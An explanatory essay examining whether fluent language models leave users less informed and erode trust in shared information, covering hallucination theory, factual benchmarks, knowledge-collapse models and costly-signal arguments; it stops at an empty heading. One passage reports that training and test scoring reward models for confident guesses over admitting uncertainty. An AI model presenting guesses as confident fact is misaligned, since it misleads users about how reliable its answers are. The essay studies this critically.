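# Do fluent language models erode trust in shared information and leave users less well informed?

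## The two claims and their terms

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text, and one that predicts text well can also write fluently on almost any subject. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a product that lets people converse with a language model. An AI search answer is a summary that a language model writes and a search engine shows above its links or in place of them. People ask these products about health, law and the news, so it matters how the answers affect what readers know and how much they trust everything else they read.

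*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) is an early statement of the worry. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished the work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The paper describes 21 risks in six groups. One group, "misinformation harms", concerns false or misleading statements from a model. The abstract lists this group's dangers, including those of "creating less well-informed users and of eroding trust in shared information". Shared information means the news, reference works, official statements and research findings that people in a society can all draw on and cite to one another.

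Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" if it was well documented, or "anticipated" if its likelihood needed further analysis. They labelled all three misinformation risks "observed": spreading false information, causing material harm through bad advice in fields such as medicine or law, and leading users into unethical or illegal acts. For the first risk, however, their examples show only what models write, not what readers came to believe. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, rated false claims as likely and often produced a common name such as "America" where the right answer was a rare one.

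Loss of trust has no label of its own. It appears as something that misinformed people and misinformation from language technologies "may" cause at scale, and the studies cited for it concern older kinds of online misinformation. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), the conference version, kept that "may" and listed relying too heavily on chatbots that seem human as an anticipated risk. In 2022, the researchers therefore classed the falsehoods as already occurring and the effects on people as still largely anticipated.

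Weidinger and colleagues used the idea of epistemic security to explain why a loss of trust would matter. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, define it as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. They analysed invented crises in workshops and asked what would stop a society from acting together in time. One of them later described a worst case, "epistemic babble", in The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), where information is plentiful but nobody can tell whether any of it is reliable. The article distinguishes "adversaries", who mislead on purpose, from "blunderers", who spread falsehoods by accident or with good intentions. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong in ordinary use is much closer to a blunderer than to an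 adversary.

The concept explains what a society would lose, but it is not evidence that the loss is under way. Seger (2023) argues in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* that a society needs more and more epistemic security because the crises it must handle demand more of it. Her case for concern does not depend on the present state being especially dire.

### How knowledge and trust come apart

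The 2021 sentence contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The knowledge claim is that language models leave their users less well informed. The trust claim is that they lower the public's trust in shared information.

Suppose a river floods a town and the water office publishes a notice telling residents to boil their tap water. Anna asks a chatbot, which draws on older text and answers that the town's water is safe. She believes it. She is now less well informed than if she had read the notice, but her trust in the water office hasn't changed, because she never saw the notice. Her neighbour Ben has only ever had correct answers from chatbots, but he has read so much about machine-written text that he doubts the notice when he sees it. He phones the office, confirms the notice and boils his water. Ben is as well informed as anyone in the town, but his trust in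 shared information has fallen.

Ben's doubt led to nothing worse than a telephone call. Had he ignored the warning and drunk the water, the harm would have been greater, and a fall in trust would have become a fall in knowledge. But if the warning had come from a local rumour page that gets half its stories wrong, his doubt would have been an improvement. Falling trust is a loss only where the source deserved the trust, so a survey that finds trust in a source going down doesn't show a loss unless somebody also establishes how reliable the source is.

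The knowledge claim also doesn't specify whom users are less well informed than. Anna did worse than a neighbour who read the notice, but a resident who would otherwise have asked nobody might have done better with the chatbot on most days of the year. Weidinger and colleagues did not discuss the benefits of language models, and they wrote that judging the overall balance would take a separate analysis. Their claim describes one way users can end up less well informed. Testing whether this happens overall means comparing users with people who used a search engine, a book or nothing at all.

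### Trust, reliance and discernment

Trust is a person's willingness to accept what a source says without checking it. Trustworthiness is how far the source deserves that trust, which depends on how reliable it is. *Measuring Epistemic Trust*, a social computing paper, traces the acceptance of a speaker's claim to beliefs about the speaker's competence or sincerity. This helps explain how trust in a newspaper can fall while its accuracy stays the same, since readers may come to doubt its motives.

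Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the source. Overreliance means accepting a system's answers more often than their accuracy warrants. If a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, a user who accepts 95 of the answers is relying on it too much. A user who accepts 80 matches the chatbot's overall accuracy but may not be able to tell which answers are right. If she picks her 80 at random, she will on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the right ones.

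She lacks discernment, the difference between how much a person believes true statements and how much they believe false ones. She accepts 80% of each, so her discernment is zero. Discernment matters most in studies of warnings, because a warning can make people better judges or merely harder to convince. The second effect, lower belief in true and false statements alike, is called general scepticism. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

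| | True statements believed | False statements believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a warning | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After, with general scepticism | 55% | 15% | 40 points |
| After, with better discernment | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

A study that asked only about false statements would count both outcomes as equally successful. But most of what people read in a decent newspaper is true. If 90 of 100 statements are true, the people in the table misjudge 30 of the 100 before the warning, disbelieving 27 truths and believing 3 falsehoods. Under general scepticism they are warier but misjudge more statements, 42 of the 100.

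Studies also differ in whose trust they measure and in what. They often conflate trust in chatbots, trust in news outlets and journalists, and trust in information at large. This last kind is the broad sense that one can find out what is true from publicly available information, and it is the closest to the 2021 trust claim. A fall in trust in chatbots is weak evidence for that claim, because users may just be adjusting their trust to the errors they see, and they could even return to newspapers. Evidence on trust in news is more relevant, but someone can distrust the press and still rely on an encyclopaedia or a doctor.

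### Why fluent text can be false

Weidinger and colleagues explained the source of the falsehoods with a small example. A model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", learns that "Leila" can come before "owns a" and "cat" can come after it. It may therefore give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat". That sentence is grammatical and closely resembles the training text, but this doesn't make it true. The same recombination lets a model write useful new sentences, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

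A language model learns how likely a string of words is, and likelihood is an imperfect guide to truth. Real training text includes novels, jokes, outdated facts and lies. "Pigs fly" is a common phrase, though pigs don't. "Birds can fly" and "birds cannot fly" differ by only three letters, and "Obama is president" was true for only eight years. A false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

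Four years later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the intuition into a theorem. Their starting point is that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: anything above a certain threshold counts as valid. Let m be the share that this method sorts wrongly. Then, for a model trained on error-free text,

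error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show what follows. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, no pattern gives it away, m approaches one half, and the bound on errors approaches 1. A related result says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday, and only if it was known, they got three different dates in three attempts. All three were wrong.

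The theorem applies to models fitted to the text they learn from. In the second stage of training, when developers turn a raw model into a chatbot, they could in principle remove many hallucinations by teaching it to abstain, because a program that always answers "I don't know" never errs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models have internal signals of their own uncertainty that such training could use. This evidence makes the 2021 description of a system with no grasp of truth seem too pessimistic.

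Incentives in training have instead favored confident answers over admissions of uncertainty. Developers use human ratings of answers in this stage, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns a fifth of a point on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting it doesn't know.

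*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 hard questions in fields such as law, health and business, without web search. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining doesn't change it. Of the 36 models tested in November 2025, three scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The questions were chosen so that only an expert could answer them, so the rates are a poor guide to how often everyday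 answers are wrong.

Scores have since risen steeply. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the top score, 54, on the testing firm's running scoreboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. No model on the board gets more than 68% right, so Gemini 4 Carbon can be wrong on at most 14% of the questions. The firm can refresh the test's questions, so the comparison with 2025 is loose, but the rise is hard to doubt. Ordinary chatbots have improved as well. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. That figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 20 false claims to about 10 or from 2 to about 1.

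A chatbot with web search retrieves pages and uses their text to write its answer, so it no longer depends on having seen a fact in training, and it can show links that a reader can check. Search also makes new errors possible, because the page may be wrong or the answer may misreport it. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis covers models that search. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of systems that look up legal documents, found large differences between models. In one comparison, on European data-protection law, hallucination rates ranged from 20.6% to 46.6%, while systems built on GPT-5 reached 0% in several other settings.

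Weidinger and colleagues thought that a model that is right 99% of the time might be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, so fewer errors alone do not refute the knowledge claim. Whether the more accurate model is more hazardous depends on how people respond to it, and therefore on how researchers measure what people know and whom they trust.

### Measuring knowledge and trust

Knowledge is the easier of the two to measure. Researchers ask questions with known answers and count how many each person gets right, ideally after randomly assigning people to use a chatbot, a search engine or neither. Many also ask how sure people are of each answer, since a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one. The results depend heavily on the questions, because a quiz on well-documented facts will overstate a chatbot's accuracy, and one on facts picked because models get them wrong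 will understate it.

The most common way to measure trust is to ask a question such as "How much do you trust the news?", with answers on a scale. The question is cheap to ask, and surveys can repeat it for decades, but people differ in what they take "the news" to mean. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* proposes a questionnaire of this kind for language models, which records how reliable a model seems to its users, not how reliable it is. A second way is to observe whether people change their own answer to match the chatbot's, or open a link to check it. This is closer to the definition of trust as acceptance without checking, and it can disagree with survey answers, since someone may say that chatbots are untrustworthy and still follow their advice. A third way is to look for distrust in what people write. The classifiers in *Measuring Epistemic Trust* detect expressions of distrust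 with F1 scores of 80 to 85 per cent, where F1 is a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. If answers on a seven-point trust scale have an s.d. of 1.5, a drop of 0.3 points is an effect of 0.2 s.d. Using this unit allows effect sizes to be compared across studies, but a question about chatbots still measures something different from a question about newspapers.

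Five kinds of evidence bear on the two claims. Theoretical arguments show what would follow if people responded to errors in a given way. Controlled experiments can show cause and effect, though usually over minutes or days and in an artificial setting. Measurements of deployed systems establish how often real products are wrong, but do not directly measure what people believe. Surveys cover whole populations over years, but many things besides language models may have changed people's answers in that time. Reported cases, such as an invented source in a published document, show that a problem can happen, not how often it does.

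## Why confident errors could leave users less well informed

Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that a model that is right 99% of the time might be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would be more likely to rely on it heavily and its mistakes would then have more serious consequences. They hedged the point with "arguably" and gave no figures, but hypothetical figures can show when it holds.

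### Rare errors and heavy reliance

Suppose users accept 5% of the poor model's answers and 95% of the good model's, and can't tell which answers are right.

| | Answers accepted | True beliefs gained | False beliefs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model, 100 questions | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Good model, 100 questions | 95 | about 94 | about 1 |
| Good model, 1,000 questions | 950 | about 940 | 9.5 |

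With equal use, the good model causes fewer false beliefs than the poor one, even though people accept nearly everything it produces. It causes more only if people ask it more than about 263 questions for every 100 they ask the poor model. Each of the good model's errors also does more harm if people ask it about medicines and ask the poor model about films. On these figures, the good model does more total harm once the increase in use, multiplied by the increase in harm per error, exceeds about 2.6. This would happen, for example, if people asked it twice as many questions and each error did one and a half times the harm.

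Even a useful product could easily meet that low standard. The same 1,000 questions also give users about 940 true beliefs, and whether users end up less well informed depends on where they would otherwise have looked for answers. If they would have accepted 95% of the answers there too, a reference book that is right 99.5% of the time would have left them with about 5 false beliefs, half as many as the model. A web forum that is right 90% of the time would have left them with 95, about ten times as many as the model. Users who would not have asked anyone would have kept their existing beliefs.

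A user can also acquire more false beliefs without being worse off. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and acting on a wrong one wastes an hour. The poor model is wrong half the time, so the user would lose 30 minutes per unchecked answer on average, and she checks everything. The good model is wrong 1% of the time, so she would lose only 0.6 minutes on average, and she stops checking. She now holds a few false beliefs but loses less time overall. If a mistake would waste ten hours, her average loss would rise to six minutes and she should go back to checking.

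The argument is therefore strongest for users who don't know when to check. A model that is 99% accurate on average can be much less accurate on some subjects. For example, the 1,000 questions might include 980 on common subjects, of which the model gets 2 wrong, and 20 on obscure ones, of which it gets 8 wrong. Users who accept 95% of the answers on both kinds of subject would acquire 9.5 false beliefs, 7.6 of them from the 20 obscure questions. Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a model that often gives correct information may lead people to trust it where it is unreliable. This seems the most plausible version of their argument, since models do worse on facts that are rare in their training text and users may not be able to tell from an answer's wording that it is less reliable.

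### Small defects that accumulate

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus on answers that are slightly wrong, one-sided or too sure, which they call "careless speech". The term covers text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of several defects. It may contain an error, draw on a single school of thought, leave out vital context or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also cite nothing, cite sources it isn't based on, or summarise its sources inaccurately.

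In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, was indicted. He had not been, but Bing described an indictment and linked to a Financial Times article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. A reader who followed the link could have discovered the mistake. The researchers think subtle defects that only an expert would notice pose a greater risk.

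Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, collected examples of this subtler kind. They showed answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search to ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, in group discussions about vaccines, opioid addiction and violence by a partner. One answer advised victims of violence to set clear boundaries. The advice contains no false statement and would suit many relationships, but a professional explained that announcing boundaries to an abusive partner can provoke further abuse. Others said that a safety plan always comes first, so an answer that omits it is harmful even if the rest is accurate. The researchers had told participants beforehand that language models can be inaccurate, which may have made them more critical. The study shows that such defects exist and that a fact-checker would miss them,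 but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish the immediate harm to a person who forms a false belief from a slower, collective harm. They argue that the collective harm begins because models are more likely to produce statements that appear often in their training text, so they tend to repeat majority accounts and neglect minority ones. People then publish and repeat what the models write, later models train on that text, and the range of accounts narrows further.

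The definition of careless speech is so broad that the argument is hard to test. Many newspaper articles and most lectures leave out context or cite nothing, so finding careless speech in chatbot answers can't alone show that chatbots make people worse informed than those sources do. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless, and that the long-term harms are hard to measure.

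How far errors accumulate also depends on how fast people correct them. Suppose that 1% of the true statements in a body of text become false each time somebody rewrites it. If nobody corrects anything, 18% of the statements are false after 20 rounds. If readers correct a quarter of the false statements in each round, the share levels off at about 4%. Wachter and colleagues make a reasonable case that errors are entering text faster and being corrected more slowly, because generating plausible text takes little effort while finding its mistakes takes expertise and time. But a chatbot can also help a reader find mistakes, and they don't establish which effect is larger.

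Research on models trained on other models' text goes by the name "model collapse". Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, reproduces an example from an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained each generation of a small model on the output of the one before. The starting text was about medieval church towers, but by the ninth generation the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed this research and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict. They concluded that certain predictions rest on conditions unlike those of real training, and that several of the best-known scenarios are "readily avoidable". This weakens the claim that errors must build up as models learn from each other's text, but it concerns only the quality of future models, and people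 could still repeat each other's chatbot errors even if no model ever collapsed.

### Plausibility in place of judgment

A more radical argument holds that correct answers are a problem too. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) use "Epistemia" for a condition in which the plausibility of a text replaces evaluation of it. They describe the result as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

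They describe a language model as taking a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on probabilities learned from text. The process involves no beliefs about the world, they argue, and nothing inside the model separates a true continuation from a false one. They write that making the model larger "sharpens likelihood, not validity". They also compare human and machine judgment at seven stages, from perception to values, and find that the two differ at every stage, even when they produce the same words.

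Even if models hold no beliefs, that may not matter to a reader. Tide tables and thermometers have no beliefs either, but people rightly trust them because their readings are usually correct, which anyone can check without knowing how they work. Chatbots can be tested the same way, and the steep rise in scores on factual questions is hard to reconcile with the view that scale adds only fluency. Larger models also have internal signals of uncertainty, which are evidence against the claim that true and false continuations are indistinguishable inside the model.

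Quattrociocchi and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that newer systems, which add search and other tools to the model, look more and more reliable without having what normally makes reliability possible. This argument is unpersuasive if the systems really do become more reliable, but it is stronger as a point about which subjects they are reliable on. Users of a tide table know where its reliability ends because it covers only tides, while a chatbot writes with the same assurance about well-known and obscure subjects, so its users have to work out for themselves where it stops being reliable.

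The other half of the argument concerns how readers compare sources, and doesn't depend on beliefs. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot selects, compares and explains in one step, producing a single text that may hide the differences between its sources. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that such systems "succeed precisely by making evaluation optional".

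Even before language models, however, people accepted much of what they know without checking it. Few readers check an encyclopaedia, and few patients check their doctor's reading of the research. They rely on editors, examiners and other doctors to do that. This lets people know far more than they could verify themselves, so skipping the checks is not a loss in itself. It becomes a loss if so many people skip them that too few are left to find errors and work out new answers. Economists have used formal models of incentives to study whether this could happen.

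### Cheap answers and a narrower range of knowledge

Peterson defined "knowledge collapse" as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, as quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026). In his example, reported by The Decoder, a user asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". Many economists would accept that answer, so it is not a hallucination, but a user who hears only this answer never learns about the other explanations.

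In his simulation, each member of a community chooses between paying full price for a sample from the whole range of true knowledge and paying less for AI-assisted content. AI output clusters around the centre of the range, where the common ideas are. What individuals learn spills over to the rest of the community, so each choice affects public beliefs. With the default settings, a 20% discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

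The figure describes the simulation, not any actual society. Peterson lets the simulated people seek out rare ideas if they see that these are valuable, and enough well-informed people can prevent the collapse. But Peterson assumes in the model that AI output is narrow. A chatbot that answered the inflation question with five competing explanations could widen the range of explanations seen by someone who would otherwise have stopped at the first search result.

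### Better advice and less learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without assuming that AI is narrow or that anyone trusts it too much. Its model separates general knowledge, which everybody can use, from knowledge of a person's own situation. The Stone Center's summary of the model, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), gives the example of an investor who needs to understand shares, bonds and the state of the economy, but also her own income, plans and tolerance for risk.

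The model assumes that a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and that the second is useless without the first. Studying a problem produces both, but people study for the sake of their own decisions, because one person's contribution to shared general knowledge is too small to benefit that person noticeably. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model treats AI as a source of personal advice that replaces some of what people would have learned about their own situations. In the basic version, this advice adds nothing to shared general knowledge.

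Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by the precision of the public's best estimate of how things stand. The stock in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + cE) + D

where E is the total effort people put into learning, c is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock, and D is how far the world drifts in one period. Take a stock of 4, a contribution cE of 1 and a drift of 0.05. Then 1/X′ is 1/5 + 0.05, or 0.25, and the stock stays at 4. If effort halves and remains there, the stock falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually to about 2.9.

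In the full model, effort would fall below half. When there is less general knowledge, a person gains less from studying her own case, so she studies less and general knowledge falls again. The size of the decline depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which measures how sharply people cut back when the reward for effort falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34%.

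Acemoglu and colleagues show that 4 is also the critical value of ε. When the stock X is very small, drift destroys an amount proportional to X² in each period, so maintaining the stock takes effort proportional to X². At that size, the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, and people respond with effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, this exponent is above 2, so people's effort shrinks faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock, and a small stock declines to zero.

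With an elasticity above 4, a society can settle at a high level of knowledge or at zero, depending on where it starts. More accurate AI raises the minimum starting stock of knowledge needed to reach the high level, and beyond a certain accuracy, society always ends at zero. With an elasticity below 4, any positive starting stock leads to the same positive level, which falls as AI accuracy rises. In both cases, under a technical condition, welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point (which can be zero) and then falls.

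The loss in this model doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. Each person does better by using the advice, given what everyone else knows, but no one considers how much their own study benefits others. The user who sensibly stopped checking the 99% model was also better off herself. But if her checks used to lead to public corrections, other people lost the benefit of those corrections.

### How much the model's assumptions matter

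Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical", and the critical elasticity of 4 comes from the particular formulas they chose. In one extension, the public part of learning need not grow in proportion to effort. If it grows only with the square root of effort, the critical elasticity rises to 8.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It probably varies widely between fields. Licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning however good AI advice is, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. Someone who only wants to fix a spreadsheet has no such reason. The objection is strong against predictions of total collapse, but weaker against the milder result that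 better AI reduces the stock of knowledge, which holds at every elasticity in the basic model.

That milder result depends instead on the assumption that AI contributes no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI supplies a constant flow of new general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then can't settle at zero, though it still shrinks as personal advice improves. But they hold the flow fixed. If the progress that improves the advice also speeds up discovery, as Kallel and El Louadi propose, the stock can grow. Similarly, if AI helps people pool what they know, the pessimistic result holds only if pooling improves slowly enough.

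In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that everyone in the model learns only for private gain. Real societies also include people who mainly preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in evolutionary anthropology, who are past childbearing age and help to raise the young. These people's contribution doesn't fall when AI gives younger people better advice. Adding them to the model removes the trap at zero, for the same mathematical reason that a constant flow from AI does. It doesn't by itself stop the decline above zero, since everyone else still learns less. The argument also depends on societies continuing to employ and train teachers, editors and researchers.

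The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge also looks too strong for many everyday questions. A patient who takes the right dose benefits whether or not she understands the drug. In such cases, people could keep making good decisions while understanding less and less about them. That would soften the model's conclusion about welfare but still support the claim that users become less well informed.

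Anthropologists were studying a similar problem, called Rogers' paradox, long before chatbots. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so copying spreads, but as it does, fewer people keep track of a changing world. The population may end up no better off than if nobody could copy. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that can also learn from an AI system and found that the paradox persists. It disappears when people who copy a wrong answer notice the mistake and then learn for themselves. Much therefore depends on whether people discover mistakes. They soon find out when a recipe fails, but may never learn that an account of a historical event was slanted.

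The design of the AI system may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model of systems that gather what people believe and feed it back to them. In this model, specialised systems, trained on data from one community or topic, improve learning in every setting studied. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one subject. Today's general-purpose chatbots are closer to the global system, although several compete and many consult specialised sources.

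Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that the effort AI saves people is wasted. A programmer who no longer spends an afternoon on a routine bug may use the time to write better documentation, which adds to public knowledge. They recall that Plato's Socrates expected writing to ruin memory, and that printing caused similar alarm before it spread knowledge. They don't treat this history as proof, because writing and printing stored and carried the results of reasoning, whereas AI can take over the reasoning.

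These disagreements can be tested. If the incentive argument is right, public contributions should fall most where AI gives good answers and people contribute only to solve their own problems, and least where people contribute out of professional duty or for their reputation. Questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But a count of public questions doesn't show whether programmers have stopped working problems out or now do so in private chats. Other people lose access to the reasoning in both cases, but the programmer learns less only if they have stopped working problems out.

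## Why doubt about machine text could spread to all text

The trust claim is that language models will lead people to trust newspapers, encyclopaedias and official notices less. This could be false even if chatbots misinform some of their users. The main theoretical argument for the claim starts from readers' long-standing use of writing quality to judge authors they don't know.

### Good prose as a sign of care

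In 2022, people who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a Bob Dylan book compared photographs online and found that their signatures, which a machine had made, were identical. The ink looked right, but the buyers had wanted something that Dylan himself had signed. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) open with this case and argue that people value much written text in a similar way. A student's essay is evidence of what the student knows, and a carefully tailored letter is evidence of real interest, because both are harder to produce without that knowledge or interest. Once a model can write either in seconds, the reader can infer much less about the sender's knowledge or interest.

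Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence, even if its author never used AI. Something similar happened in 2017, before chatbots were widely used, when scripts submitted millions of automated comments on internet rules to an American regulator, some in the names of citizens who had taken no part. After that, even a comment that a person had written was weaker evidence that a citizen cared about the rules.

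Economists call evidence of this kind a costly signal. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) explains when easier writing destroys it. Suppose a convincing article on vaccines takes two hours for someone who knows the subject and ten hours for someone who doesn't, and being believed is worth six hours' work to either of them. Only the person who knows the subject will write it, so readers can take the article as proof of knowledge. If AI cuts both times to a few minutes, both people will write one, and the article no longer proves knowledge. If AI only halves the times, to one hour and five, the article still proves knowledge when being believed is worth four hours' work, but not when it is worth six. A partial reduction in writing time therefore destroys the signal first where the writer has most to gain from being believed.

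The effect on a reader follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 70 of every 100 articles are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 20% of the unreliable ones are well written. That makes 63 reliable and 6 unreliable well-written articles, so a well-written article is reliable with probability 63/69, or 91%. If language models raise the well-written share of unreliable articles to 90%, the 6 become 27 and the probability falls to 63/90, or 70%. Readers then have good reason to trust well-written articles less, even those from reliable sources whose work has not got worse.

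In the same example, a badly written article was reliable with probability 7/31, or 23%, before the change and 70% afterwards, the same as a polished one. Readers who adjust correctly trust polished articles less and clumsy ones more, and their average confidence across all 100 articles stays at 70%. They are worse at telling reliable articles from unreliable ones, but they aren't more distrustful overall. For average trust to fall as well, unreliable articles must become more common, or readers must come to think that they have. Language models could easily make them more common by reducing the effort of writing. If the number of unreliable articles triples from 30 to 90 while the number of reliable ones stays at 70, the chance that an article is reliable drops to 44%.

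There is some evidence from science that the cue has weakened. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They estimated from each abstract's wording whether a model had helped to write it, and scored its complexity by sentence and word length. Among papers from 2023 onwards, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if the paper showed no sign of AI help, but a lower chance if it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

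Kusumegi and colleagues judge prose by its long words and research by whether it was published, and both measures are rough. The detector also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, and some reviewers may have marked papers down because they recognised a machine's style. The study doesn't claim to show cause and effect. Still, the pattern is at least as strong as the lost-cue argument requires, because the link between style and quality only had to fade, and among AI-assisted papers it reversed.

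The same study suggests that judging papers by their prose was partly unfair. Researchers who adopted language models went on to post between 36% and 60% more papers than similar researchers who did not, depending on the repository. The increase reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Many of them had presumably found it hard to write in English, so reviewers who relied on prose had been judging fluency in English as well as care.

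All this assumes that readers notice the change, and they may not. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite widespread use of AI. Readers who still trust well-written articles at 91%, when only 70% of them are reliable, haven't lost any trust, but they will pick up more false beliefs. So the loss of the cue supports the knowledge claim if readers overlook it and the trust claim if they notice it, but the same reader can't suffer both effects in full.

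### Who can do without the cue

Readers also look at who published an article. Suppose 80% of reliable articles and 10% of unreliable ones come from a named source that would suffer if it were wrong, such as a newspaper with a reputation to lose. Of the original 100 articles, 56 reliable and 3 unreliable ones come from such a source, so an article from one has a 56/59, or 95%, chance of being reliable. A model can imitate a newspaper's style, but it can't give an unknown website a record that its owner fears damaging. Wojtowicz and DeDeo list reputation, social norms and formal punishment as institutions that help keep people honest without costly signals.

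Readers don't recognize every source. The table combines the two cues, assuming that named sources write as well as equally reliable unknown ones.

| Well-written article | Chance it is reliable, before models | Chance it is reliable, after models |
|---|---|---|
| From a named, accountable source | 99% | 95% |
| From an unknown source | 70% | 34% |

An established newspaper loses very little and may even gain readers from less familiar rivals, while a careful but unknown writer loses half of her readers' confidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect this pattern because signals that take effort to produce matter most to people outside trusted networks and institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues fear the same pattern in science, where editors who can no longer judge by the writing may rely on the reputation of the author or university. That would undo some of the gains for researchers who write in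 a second language.

Readers also commonly check a claim by seeing whether several sources agree, and text that is easy to produce could weaken this check too. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a website repeats it with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. If three independent websites all report it, the probability that it is true is 64/65, or about 98%. If the three reports are rewordings of a single text, they count as only one report, and the probability is 80%. A reader who can't tell which case applies will be too doubtful in the first or too confident in the second.

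Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe how this could happen without anybody intending it. In their scenario, an AI system that gathers and publishes information with little supervision is compiling a report on market opinion. It picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news, and other systems read the report and spread it. The result could be what they call a "verification crisis", in which it becomes unclear how to settle competing claims or even check a fact. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction "epistemic erosion", and they also think it could happen without any single system behaving badly. Both works are forecasts, and the story about the company is hypothetical.

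### The cost of doubting everything

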